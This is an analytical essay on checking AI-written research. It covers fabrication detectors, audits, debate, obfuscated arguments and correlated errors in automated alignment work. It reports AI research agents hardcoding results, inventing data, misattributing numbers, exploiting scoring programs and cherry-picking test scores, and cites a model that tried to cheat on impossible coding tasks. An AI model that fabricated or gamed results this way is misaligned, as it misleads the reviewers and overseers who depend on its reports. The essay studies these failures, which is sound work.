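Six AI researchers tested FabScore's reliability on 30 of the papers. Two of them judged each flagged claim and then agreed on a verdict. They confirmed 142 of 144 detections, a precision of 98.6%, and accepted the type of fabrication FabScore had assigned in 119 of the 142. A flagged claim is therefore almost certainly wrong in some way. But the researchers examined only flagged claims, so FabScore's recall, the share of all fabrications it catches, is unknown.

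Recall may not be high. The 142 confirmed detections came from a version that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Chen and colleagues also tried OpenAI's Codex on the same 30 papers. Codex raised many more false alarms, but the researchers confirmed 270 of its 337 detections, nearly twice as many as for Claude Code. Unless Codex divided the papers into more claims, Claude Code missed at least 128 real fabrications. Since the full study used Claude Code, the 21.2% figure is probably too low for these 144 papers. If FARS is at all typical of newer systems, the figure is probably too high for them.

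The AI-written reviews that Agents4Science published of its submissions raised concerns about only 13.8% of the 1,027 fabricated claims that FabScore found there. The figure was 51.9% for data fabrication and 10.2% for experiment fabrication. The reviewers missed most of the claims mainly because they worked from the text, and a fabricated result such as a hardcoded success rate need not contradict anything else in the paper. Of the 49 reviews that caught any fabrication, 63.3% did so by spotting a contradiction within the paper, and only 4.1% by noticing that the code and the paper disagreed.

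### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

The BiCA script made up its success rate. A reported number can also be a genuine measurement of something other than what the paper claims, and this may be the more common problem among more recent agents. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, in which nine recent agents each wrote follow-ups to the same fifteen scientific papers. The benchmark's AI judge failed 114 of the 135 submissions on integrity. Submissions failed 1% of the checks for hardcoded values and 52% of the checks that the code matched the paper.

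Two members of the team labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors, and traced 158 of the remaining 211 reported results to the right source. Of the other 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Such misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones after adjusting for how the team drew the sample. One paper credited its own method with a score of 0.9992 that the baseline had achieved. Another reported an error of 0.045 that was a standard deviation from a different run. A third gave an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the time in seconds that a step had taken.

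The obvious automatic test, searching the result files for the reported value, accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers because an agent's files contain so many values that nearly any number appears somewhere. A useful test must check whether the matching entry describes the same thing as the sentence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that does this by comparing words, without a language model.

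The checker first finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported value. Let C be the set of content words around the number in the paper, or in the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table. Let E be the set of words that label a matching entry, including the name of its file. Then:

score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator is the number of words the two sets share. The denominator lowers the score of long, generic labels, which overlap a little with everything. Suppose a sentence has 9 content words, a label has 11, and they share 4. Together they contain 16 different words, so the score is 4 / (4 × 3), or 0.33. The checker keeps the highest-scoring entry if its score is at least 0.12.

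A high score can still be a coincidence, because neighbouring entries in a table of results often have almost the same labels. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which are false values made by moving the last digit up or down by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. For 0.8749, the decoys range from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The checker certifies the number only if it scores higher than every decoy.

Two examples show how the rules work. One paper reported that a measure of entropy rose to 0.8749 bits, and two entries in the agent's files matched that value. The better match, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a value of 0.87487, scored 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder, a component that processes sensor data. That value occurred 24 times in the files, so a simple search would have accepted it. But the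 best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, just under the threshold, so the checker did not certify the claim. Human labelers agreed in both cases, marking the first number as traceable and the second as coming from the wrong source.

The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those 85 (92%) were traceable. It achieves this accuracy by certifying cautiously, so it finds only about a third of the traceable numbers after adjusting for sampling. Most of the numbers it leaves uncertified are also traceable. Among these, 57% were traceable in the sample that the team held back for the final test, and 72% in the earlier sample. A reviewer can therefore rely on a certified number but should treat an uncertified one as unchecked, not suspect.

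The word score accounted for most of the separation between right and wrong sources. The decoys did not improve precision on the human-labelled claims, but they cut the share of deliberately false values that the checker accepted from 18.9% to 1.3%. Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. The two work best together. Of the claims that the team had not used for tuning, 52 were accepted by both, and 51 of those were traceable.

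The team then ran the checker on 99 submissions. It certified 76% of the numbers from OpenAI's astra-6 and 63% of those from its sol-5.6, but only 8% to 17% of those from each of the other seven agents. The benchmark's judge rated the integrity of Anthropic's opus-5.5 almost as highly as that of sol-5.6, but the checker certified only 14% of opus-5.5's numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge looked at a few headline figures, which opus-5.5 usually reported correctly, while many of its other numbers were harder to trace. They would need more human labels to confirm this.

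The checker shows where a number came from, but not whether the experiment was sound. If the BiCA script had saved its random numbers in a file under the heading "success rate", the checker might well have certified them, so the code has to be checked as well.

### The ScientistOne audit

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, checked numbers and methods separately. In May 2026 the Google team published an audit of five research systems, including its own, ScientistOne. Each system worked on five optimisation problems from computer engineering, such as scheduling database transactions, and wrote three papers on each. All five used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The audit applied four checks to the resulting 75 papers:

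- **Score:** run the submitted code on the benchmark's official scoring program and see whether the paper's main score comes out again, within a small tolerance.
- **Task rules:** ask several AI judges whether the code exploits the scoring program or breaks the rules in some other way, and go with the majority.
- **References:** look up whether each cited work exists.
- **Method:** ask AI judges whether the paper's method section describes the algorithm in the code, and again go with the majority.

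| System | Scores reproduced | Papers that broke task rules | Invented references | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

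The score check covers 12 papers per system because the score on one problem depends on hardware speed. The rule and method results for AI Scientist-v2 are weak evidence about that system, because Meng and colleagues attribute most of its rule violations and some of its method mismatches to a poor fit between its design and the benchmark.

A reproducible score is weak evidence that a paper describes its method correctly. DeepScientist's scores reproduced in 11 of 12 papers, but only 5 of its 15 method sections matched the code. AutoResearchClaw did worst on methods, because the part of the system that wrote the papers was given no information about how the solution worked and made up an algorithm to go with the results. One of its papers reported a score of 3,311, within 3% of the score from rerunning the code. The paper described a quick way of estimating costs without running the full simulator,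 but the code ran the full simulator every time.

Four of AI Scientist-v2's seven score failures happened because the system submitted code from one experiment and reported the score from another. In one case, the submitted code scored 22.79 but the paper reported 25.39.

ScientistOne's near-perfect results are less impressive than they look, because the same team designed the system and the audit. ScientistOne checks each claim in its drafts against a recorded source before it finishes a paper, so it ought to do well in an audit that checks much the same thing. People also reviewed every failure that the first three checks flagged, but nobody searched systematically for failures that the checks had missed, and there were at least two. On a problem that involves rearranging a table so that a language model can reuse earlier work, a ScientistOne paper and a DeepScientist paper both raised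 their scores by putting values under the wrong column names, which the scoring program did not detect. Only one of five judges flagged the ScientistOne paper and only two flagged the other, so both count as clean in the results table. Meng and colleagues report both cases themselves.

### When the numbers are right

FabScore verified 97.9% of the claims it extracted from FARS papers. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report human reviews of the papers, which help show whether correct numbers are enough to make a paper good. Their company, Analemma, ran the system for 417 hours and produced 166 machine learning papers at about $1,120 each. Volunteer reviewers with access to the code and logs then wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers.

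The average rating was 3.17 out of 10. Only 17.7% of reviews gave a 6, the threshold for acceptance, and none gave more. Reviewers found weaknesses in the experiments in 92.9% of reviews, including every review that gave a 6, but most of these weaknesses did not make any reported number false. The most common complaints were that the tests covered too few datasets or that the findings might not hold in other settings. Many reviewers also wanted stronger baselines or ablations, which are runs with one component removed to see what it contributes. In 22.7% of reviews, they described a flaw in the design, such as an unfair comparison or the omission of unfavourable runs.

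The assessment was not independent, since Analemma recruited the reviewers and two of them work there. But any bias would presumably have raised the ratings, so the low scores are fairly credible. The papers were also short by design, though reviewers were instructed not to penalise length.

The reviewers recorded integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers (28%), whereas FabScore found fabrications in only 3 of 30. Part of the gap exists because the reviewers also counted other problems, such as invented references. But 21 reviews described fabricated experimental results, so FabScore may have missed some fabrications in FARS papers too.

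An independent reading of one FARS paper shows how accurate measurements can fail to support a conclusion. In *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?*, Lei Mao (2026) examined "Cap-and-Spill", which proposes a way to speed up a type of language model that sends each token (a piece of text) to one of several specialised parts. The baseline reserves room for 43 tokens in every delivery, the most that might ever be needed, and most of that room goes unused. Cap-and-Spill delivers up to 16 tokens in a first pass and any overflow in a second, which the paper reports is faster.

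Mao could not see why Cap-and-Spill should be faster than the baseline, since a second pass big enough for the worst case would need room for the other 27 tokens, bringing the total back to 43. Mao therefore asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to assume the reported timings were real and examine the released code. Claude attributed the whole advantage to defects in the baseline's program, which made the CPU and GPU wait for each other 17 times, compared with 4 for Cap-and-Spill, and allocated new memory and made extra copies on every call. The Cap-and-Spill program also had room for only 16 tokens in its second pass, so it would silently drop tokens when more than 16 overflowed.

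This evidence comes from one blog post about one paper, and Mao relied on an AI model's reading of the code without rerunning it. If that reading is right, the paper's conclusion would be unsupported even if every timing matched the correct log entry, because the two programs differed in several ways besides the two-pass design. Testing whether that design is faster would require repairing the baseline and timing both programs again.

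## From checked claims to a verdict on the conclusion

The Cap-and-Spill paper may have reported every timing correctly and still drawn the wrong conclusion from them. To learn how often AI-written research fails this way, evaluators have to mark its interpretations separately from its findings. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) did this for an AI system, also called Kosmos, that explores a dataset supplied by a scientist. In a run of up to 12 hours, the system writes analysis code, reads papers and forms hypotheses. It then produces reports in which every statement cites code or a publication.

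### How accurate Kosmos's statements were

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and sorted them into three types. Data-analysis statements give the result of a calculation, literature statements repeat what earlier papers found, and synthesis statements interpret the findings. Expert scientists then marked each statement as supported or refuted. They could read the report but not the code or papers behind it, so they had to redo the analysis or search the literature themselves.

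| Type of statement | Accurate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The paper gives only the percentages and the total of 102. The other counts are an inference, the whole numbers that fit.

Synthesis statements were the least accurate type, at 57.9%, and they matter most because a reader mainly wants to know what the findings mean. They made up less than a fifth of the sample, so the overall figure of 79.4% mostly reflects the other types. If Kosmos had got every synthesis statement wrong and everything else right, it would have scored 83 out of 102, or 81.4%, which is higher than its actual score. The 57.9% is imprecise, since a 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 19 runs from about 36% to 77%, but the gap between synthesis and the other types is probably real.

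The 57.9% for synthesis statements doesn't account for errors in the findings behind them, because the experts were instructed to assume those findings were correct and judge only whether the interpretation was a reasonable inference. Suppose an interpretation rests on two data-analysis findings, each with an 85.5% chance of being right, and errors are independent. The chance that both findings and the inference are sound is 0.855 × 0.855 × 0.579, or about 42%.

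The marking was also lenient in places. Experts could accept a literature statement even if the evidence for part of it was inconclusive. When an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear or incomplete, the team clarified it and asked again. Clarifying statements is reasonable if the aim is to measure what Kosmos found, but readers of its report see only the original wording.

Mitchener and colleagues think the synthesis statements failed mainly because Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. One refuted statement came from a study of mice whose brains had cooled into a state like hibernation. Kosmos found that lipids with polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane lipid in the cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. The difference was statistically significant, and Kosmos interpreted it as a way the brain adapts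 to cold. The expert doubted that such a small shift would affect the membranes, and noted that untreated mice fell between the two groups.

Kosmos dates from November 2025, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The problem with averaging them is not.

### Combining the verdicts

Suppose a conclusion depends on five statements, each with a 79.4% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.794⁵, or about 32%, although the average accuracy per statement is still 79.4%.

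An "all must pass" rule, like Ought's weakest-link rule, reflects this. But it is too strict for a whole report, because most reports contain statements that the conclusion does not need. Each discovery in a Kosmos report has about 25 claims. At the same accuracy, all 25 would be right only about 0.3% of the time, so nearly every discovery would fail, including many whose main finding was sound.

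A better method is to weight each claim by how much the conclusion depends on it. Suppose a flood agency reads the RillNet abstract to decide whether to start using satellite images, and one of the abstract's eight claims is false. Whichever claim it is, the average is 87.5% and the abstract fails under "all must pass". But the agency loses its reason to use the images if the false claim is that the improvement comes mainly from them, and only some background if it is the opening claim, that forecasts are least accurate for small rivers.

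The same five statements can give very different answers, depending on how the conclusion uses them:

| What the conclusion needs | Chance that it has enough support |
|---|---|
| All five statements | 32% |
| Two particular statements and any one of the other three | 62% |
| Any one of the five | 99.96% |

These figures assume that errors are independent. If the five statements are instead always right or wrong together, the chance that all are right is 79.4%. If their errors tend to occur in different cases, the chance can drop to zero, because five error rates of 20.6% add up to more than 100%, so every case could contain at least one error. Knowing how reliable each statement is therefore only narrows the chance that all five are right to between 0% and 79.4%.

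Even a correct calculation shows only whether the conclusion has support. A conclusion can be true although the argument for it fails.

The main difficulty with weighting by dependence is working out what depends on what. This judgement concerns the whole paper and can be wrong even when the verdict on every claim is right. AI systems have had difficulty with this sort of task. The models Javaji and colleagues tested in 2025 did poorly at connecting claims with their evidence, and Kosmos was least accurate when combining findings. A reviewer should at least list the inference from the claims to the conclusion as a separate item ("these three results show that the images caused the improvement") and check it like any other claim.

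### Where correct steps guarantee the conclusion

In mathematics, "all must pass" can be exactly the right rule. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results. Valid steps add no uncertainty, so a proof with a million of them is as secure as a proof with ten. Barring a bug in the program, all three assumptions of claim-by-claim review hold:

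- **Coverage:** Lean rejects a proof that leaves out a necessary step.
- **Separability:** each step names everything it relies on, so Lean can check it without interpreting the rest.
- **Combination rule:** if every step passes, the theorem follows.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-written proof of this kind. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. An internal OpenAI system proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity in finite time, which settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours and that GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 to write it in Lean and verify it.

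Someone who trusts Lean does not need to check the proof's steps but still has to read the theorem, because Lean checks the proof against the statement as written, which may not be what its author meant. Suppose a definition of "smooth solution" accidentally contained two contradictory requirements. No flow could satisfy both, so Lean would accept a proof that no smooth solution exists, but we would learn nothing about fluids from it.

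A theorem can also state what its author intended and still be narrower than its headline. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) says the result shows that the equations can sometimes "blow up". In OpenAI's proof, the blow-up happens while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, as Live Science reported in September 2026. The official prize problem allows such a force, but whether a fluid can blow up without one is a different question.

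Lean cannot establish whether a theorem matters or who deserves credit for it. This theorem is clearly important, but the credit is disputed. Willison reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster complains that OpenAI began its work only after hearing that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working on related problems.

Most research papers don't support their conclusions this securely. In an empirical paper, each step from the data to the conclusion is only probable, and errors in different steps may be correlated.

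### Correct results and an overconfident assessment

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, examine a case where errors that occur together could be disastrous. The authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, and their subject is the plan to have AI agents take over alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Each generation of agents would help to show that the next is safe. The paper assumes that the agents are not scheming, meaning that they are not covertly pursuing a hidden goal, and argues that the plan could still fail:

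1. The research must lead to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. The plan succeeds only if this estimate is well calibrated and also shows that the risk is low.
2. Making the estimate involves tasks that have no clear marking criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is deciding what indirect tests reveal about behaviour that would be too dangerous to test directly. Another is combining evidence whose errors are correlated.
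3. The research will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody notices, whether people or AI agents carry it out.
4. These errors will probably be harder to find in the agents' work. Training agents to win human approval favours the mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents also make unfamiliar kinds of mistake, share more of them with one another, produce more work to check, and may use arguments that people cannot follow.
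5. In most fields, later research or practical failures expose mistakes. Here, developers might release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.
6. Agents must therefore do these tasks reliably the first time, and nobody yet has a proven way to train them to.

Combining evidence is the most troubling problem for claim-by-claim review, because it can go wrong even if every individual result is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is safe. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten fails at once.

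Suppose ten tests look for a dangerous fault, and each misses it 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten tests miss the fault is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose the tests share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they all miss the fault when it is false. Each test can still miss the fault 20% of the time overall, if it misses 15.8% of the time when the assumption holds. But the chance that all ten miss is now at least 5%, about half a million times higher. That is slightly worse than using just two independent tests, which would both miss the fault 4% of the time.

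The effect on a safety assessment is just as large. Suppose there was a 10% chance before testing that the agent had the fault, and ten tests, each with a 20% miss rate and no false alarms, all find nothing. An assessor who treats the tests as independent would put the remaining risk at about 1 in 88 million. Accounting for the shared assumption raises it to about 1 in 180. A claim-by-claim reviewer would find no mistake in any of the ten papers, because each would report its miss rate correctly.

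Correlated errors can come from the agents, which may share training data and weights, from human reviewers with the same biases, or from methods that the whole field uses. Some links are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique. A reviewer who compared the papers two at a time would miss others. For example, suppose three tests each miss a fault half the time, and the third misses it exactly when the other two give the same result. Any two tests could still be independent, but all three would then miss the fault a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth that full independence would give.

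Bowkis and colleagues suggest that assessors could map the links with Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one statement depends on others. An assessor could also rely on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them. The team also suggests condensing a body of research into a few new studies that people can check. A more direct check would be to run all ten tests on models with known faults and see whether the tests miss the same faults. That would help only if the new agent's faults resembled the known ones, which might be the very assumption the tests share.

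Bowkis and colleagues' argument is mostly conceptual, and they do not measure how strongly AI agents' research errors are correlated. Their evidence about current models concerns single outputs, such as a finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. The ScientistOne audit contains a small example of errors coinciding, in which four of its five AI judges missed the same trick with column names in one paper, so the majority vote cleared it.

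Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that people need only build an AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have reason to trust, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. The system's work would be at a human level and in their own field, so they could understand it. A system with poor research taste could still try many ideas, and people could keep the interesting results and have models replicate them many times. Leike concedes that Anthropic worked for much of 2025 on hard tasks that lack clear marking criteria and made little progress.

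Jacob Pfau, who later co-wrote the May 2026 paper with Bowkis, argued in a comment on Leike's post that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that a field run by one model, or a few similar ones, would lose this protection. Judgement calls also run through all of the work, down to what to plot and which patterns to mention, so a reviewer cannot check them separately. Pfau also expected the agents' judgement to become less reliable as they moved beyond what human examples could teach them.

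In an answer in the same thread, apparently Leike's, the writer agrees that correlated errors are a worry but expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time. People could then adjust the agents' instructions to avoid errors they had noticed. The writer also thinks most small judgement calls do not matter much.

Replication is a weak answer to Pfau's objection. In the example with ten tests, repeating them could reduce the 15.8% miss rate but not the 5% chance of a false assumption. Human review is a better answer, because a person might question the assumption. If reviewers noticed a false assumption four times out of five, the chance of an undetected one would fall from 5% to about 1%. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people will understand the agents' work well enough to notice false assumptions, and neither side has much evidence on this.

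### Flaws that nobody can locate

A reviewer who suspects a shared assumption can name it, but some arguments are almost certainly wrong somewhere, and nobody can tell where. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (2020). They had been testing debate on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. Both debaters broke their arguments into smaller claims, and the judge followed only one branch at a time. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that the honest debater, who defended the right answer, could lead the judge to the flaw in the other side's argument. But the dishonest debater could often build a large argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

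Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to be the product of smaller primes, though nobody has published what they are. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it has no such factors picks some number X and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater can be certain that at least one of these is false, because quick tests show the number is not prime. But to say which one, the debater would have to learn something about the number's factors, which is extremely hard. Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would fool a judge for long, since the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes, but the physics arguments were harder to dismiss.

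They also describe how a dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw is hard to locate. The debater picks a relevant claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that otherwise has about a 50% chance of being true. The debater argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process with other claims. Ten independent claims of this kind have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of all being true, yet the honest debater may have no reason to attack any one of them over the others.

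Spot checks do not help much when a conclusion depends on every step of a long argument. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If it would take 50 wrong steps to make the conclusion fail, the same 20 checks would find at least one of them about 64% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust this sort of argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or if its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong.

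Rejecting every long argument would be a mistake, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. In one of the honest physics arguments, the debaters had already made around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. Their sharpest disagreement at the ends of the branches was over a claim that one considered about 100% likely and the other 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single small claim.

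Lean avoids the problem because it checks every step. AI reviewers now make it feasible to check every step of many ordinary arguments, but they make mistakes. A reviewer that wrongly flagged 1% of sound steps would raise about ten false alarms in a 1,000-step argument. If it also flagged the real flaw, a person would have to examine about 11 steps instead of 1,000. This would not help if the reviewer tended to miss that kind of flaw. *Debate update* is also about a debater who is trying to win, and a research system may have no such aim, although training it to please reviewers could push it in that direction. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* states the problem mathematically and outlines one possible approach, but a theoretical result would still need testing on real research.

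### True statements in a misleading order

An argument can mislead even when every statement in it is true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) give an example in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. Mike was violent towards Amy, they broke up, and Amy later went out with John. A misleading version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence. Each event did happen, so a checker that takes them one at a time will accept them all.

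The team built a benchmark called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new text that presented them in the shuffled order. The texts had four levels of difficulty, and the hardest changed the order least. Two people checked 200 of the misleading texts. At every level, the meaning had changed in at least 96% of the texts, while the events stayed intact in at least 98%.

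Zheng and colleagues then measured how often a checker gave an accurate summary a higher score than a misleading one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Checker | Average result |
|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 50.45% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole text | 64.23% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 65.25% |

FActScore did no better than chance, but the same model did noticeably better when it read the whole text. In this test, splitting the text removed information the model could have used.

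DoveScore is the team's own method, and it adds a check on the order of events. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as "octopuses have three hearts", which are true regardless of order. Let E be the share of events that the source supports, D the share of descriptive facts that it supports, and w the proportion of all the facts that are events. Then:

score = w × E × order + (1 − w) × D

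The order term is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. The story about Amy has three events and therefore three pairs. If the misleading version puts the outing first and keeps the other two events in order, two of the three pairs are reversed and the order term is 1/3. With no descriptive facts, the text scores 33% on DoveScore and 100% on FActScore.

This suggests that the failure comes partly from how FActScore splits a text. "The outing came before the violence" is a short, false claim that a checker could easily test if someone extracted it. A research paper can hide a similar claim, for example by presenting a hypothesis as though the authors had it before they saw the result. But a reviewer has to know which relationships to look for, and order is only one of them. Barnes and Christiano found a more general version of the problem when debaters made claims that were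 each correct but misleading together. In every round, they added a question about which answer was better given all the claims so far, so that the judge could examine the overall implication directly.

MontageLie is limited as evidence about current systems because language models wrote all the misleading texts and GPT-4o-mini is now an old and fairly weak model. Newer models would probably do better at both kinds of reading. The comparison between methods is still fair, because all three used the same model. DoveScore, which checks the order of events explicitly, scored nearly 15 percentage points higher than FActScore but only one point higher than GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text. On the hardest texts, DoveScore scored 57.87%, slightly below the 58.57% for reading the whole text.

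## Errors that no single claim in a paper contains

The misleading stories in MontageLie became checkable once someone stated the order of events as a separate claim. This also works for some faults in research papers. A paper that omits its failed runs may contain no false sentence, but "we report every run" would be false if added. Other faults are harder to turn into claims a reviewer could check.

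Reviewers often raise objections that match no specific claim in the paper. For *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025), AI researchers read 60 reviews of 41 papers that NeurIPS had rejected and marked the passages that disputed something the paper claimed. They skipped complaints about omissions, such as missing related work, which were the least likely to match a claim. They then looked for the specific claim behind each of the 168 marked objections, and could add one by hand if an automatically extracted list had missed it. Even without those complaints, 48 of the objections (29%) disputed no particular claim.

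### Experiments left out of the paper

Suppose RillNet's developers compare its forecasts with and without satellite images on twenty groups of rivers, and the images in fact make no difference on any of them. At the usual 5% significance level, each comparison has a 5% chance of looking "significant" by luck. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

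The developers then write that the images "significantly reduced the error on snow-fed rivers (p = 0.03)" and leave out the other nineteen comparisons. The sentence is true, the code does what the paper describes, a fresh run gives the same p-value, and the number appears in the right file under the right label. But a reader who assumes the developers made only one comparison will think the chance of getting a result like this by luck was 5%, when it was 64%.

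If the paper also said "this is the only comparison we made", that claim would be false, and a reviewer could refute it with a record of the runs. The developers could instead report all twenty comparisons and use a stricter threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025. This adjustment, called the Bonferroni correction, brings the chance of any false alarm back down to about 5%.

Picking the best of many runs also inflates ordinary scores. Suppose twenty versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tests each on 1,000 fresh examples. Luck typically moves a score by about 1.3 percentage points, so the best of the twenty will score about 82.4% on average. A paper that reports only this score overstates the model's accuracy, even though the score was measured correctly.

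Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, selected results in this way. Good machine learning practice is to choose between versions of a model using training and validation data, and to use the test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues collected 20 research projects, each with five finished experiments that ranked in the same order on every score. They reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

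Before the reversal, The AI Scientist-v2 chose the top experiment in 82.0% of 200 trials and never chose the bottom one. Afterwards, it chose that same top experiment in 31.5% of trials and the bottom one in 49.0%. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less. It chose the top experiment in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% afterwards.

### A design that cannot test the hypothesis

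Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested an early version of The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI had released in 2024. One of the ideas they gave it was "e-fold cross-validation". In ordinary k-fold cross-validation, a researcher splits the data into k parts and trains a model k times, testing it on a different part each time. The e-fold version is meant to save energy by adjusting the number of parts, e, to the problem.

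The system planned to try values of e from 2 to 5, but its program kept e at 2. It also never reran ordinary k-fold cross-validation for comparison. Its results still made the e-fold version look better. Beel and colleagues call this impossible, because the e-fold version can at best perform about as well as the ordinary version while using less energy.

Bayes' rule gives a general test for this kind of fault:

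odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the hypothesis is true) / P(result if it is false)

An experiment can test a hypothesis only if the probability of its results depends on whether the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis here was that adjusting e saves energy without making the estimates less reliable. The program never adjusted e, so it would have produced the same numbers either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the result is not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

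A reviewer could have caught both faults by adding two claims to check. The code contradicts "the experiment tried four values of e", and the logs contradict "both methods ran under the same conditions". But it is hard to think of the right claims to add, since these two apply to hardly any other paper. FactReview's rule about controlled comparisons covers only one common case.

One claim that applies to any experiment is that the result would have been different if the hypothesis were false, and a reviewer may need a new run to check it. For example, someone could give RillNet satellite images from the wrong week. If its forecasts improved just as much, the current state of the rivers in the images could not be the reason. Anyone with the code and some computing time could run this test, but coming up with it requires understanding how such a model might improve for the wrong reason.

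### Weak baselines and easy benchmarks

A comparison can also be accurate but too easy. Luo and colleagues studied how AI systems choose benchmarks by inventing a task that no model could have seen, in which a program must work out a hidden rule for sorting strings of coloured shapes. They made twenty datasets at five difficulty levels, gave them meaningless names, and asked each system to pick four.

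When The AI Scientist-v2 was given only the dataset names, 18.0% of the datasets it chose were from the easiest level, close to the 20% expected by chance. When it was also given the best earlier score on each dataset, that share rose to 47.1%. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets, but it chose the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. A paper from either system could report its four results correctly, and readers would have no reason to suspect that the choice of datasets was biased or arbitrary.

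The claim to add is that these four datasets are representative of the twenty. To check it, a reviewer would need the full list of datasets, some measure of their difficulty and preferably results on the other sixteen. Luo and colleagues had all the datasets because they had made them. In an established field, the reviewer has to know which benchmarks exist and which specialists consider too easy.

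The systems did not always keep to the data they were given. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a sound method should not have scored much above 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist-v2 reported at least 97% in four of twenty runs. In those runs, it had used only part of the data or made up new data, and its papers sometimes did not mention this.

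For baselines, the claim to add is "the competing method is the best available, and we gave it a fair chance". *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of AI research systems, lists the source of the baseline as the minimum evidence a reviewer needs. That would expose an outdated baseline, but not the problem in the Cap-and-Spill paper, where the baseline apparently lost because of defects in its program. To find such defects and check that the comparison was fair, a reviewer needs the baseline's code and a record of how much effort went into tuning each method.

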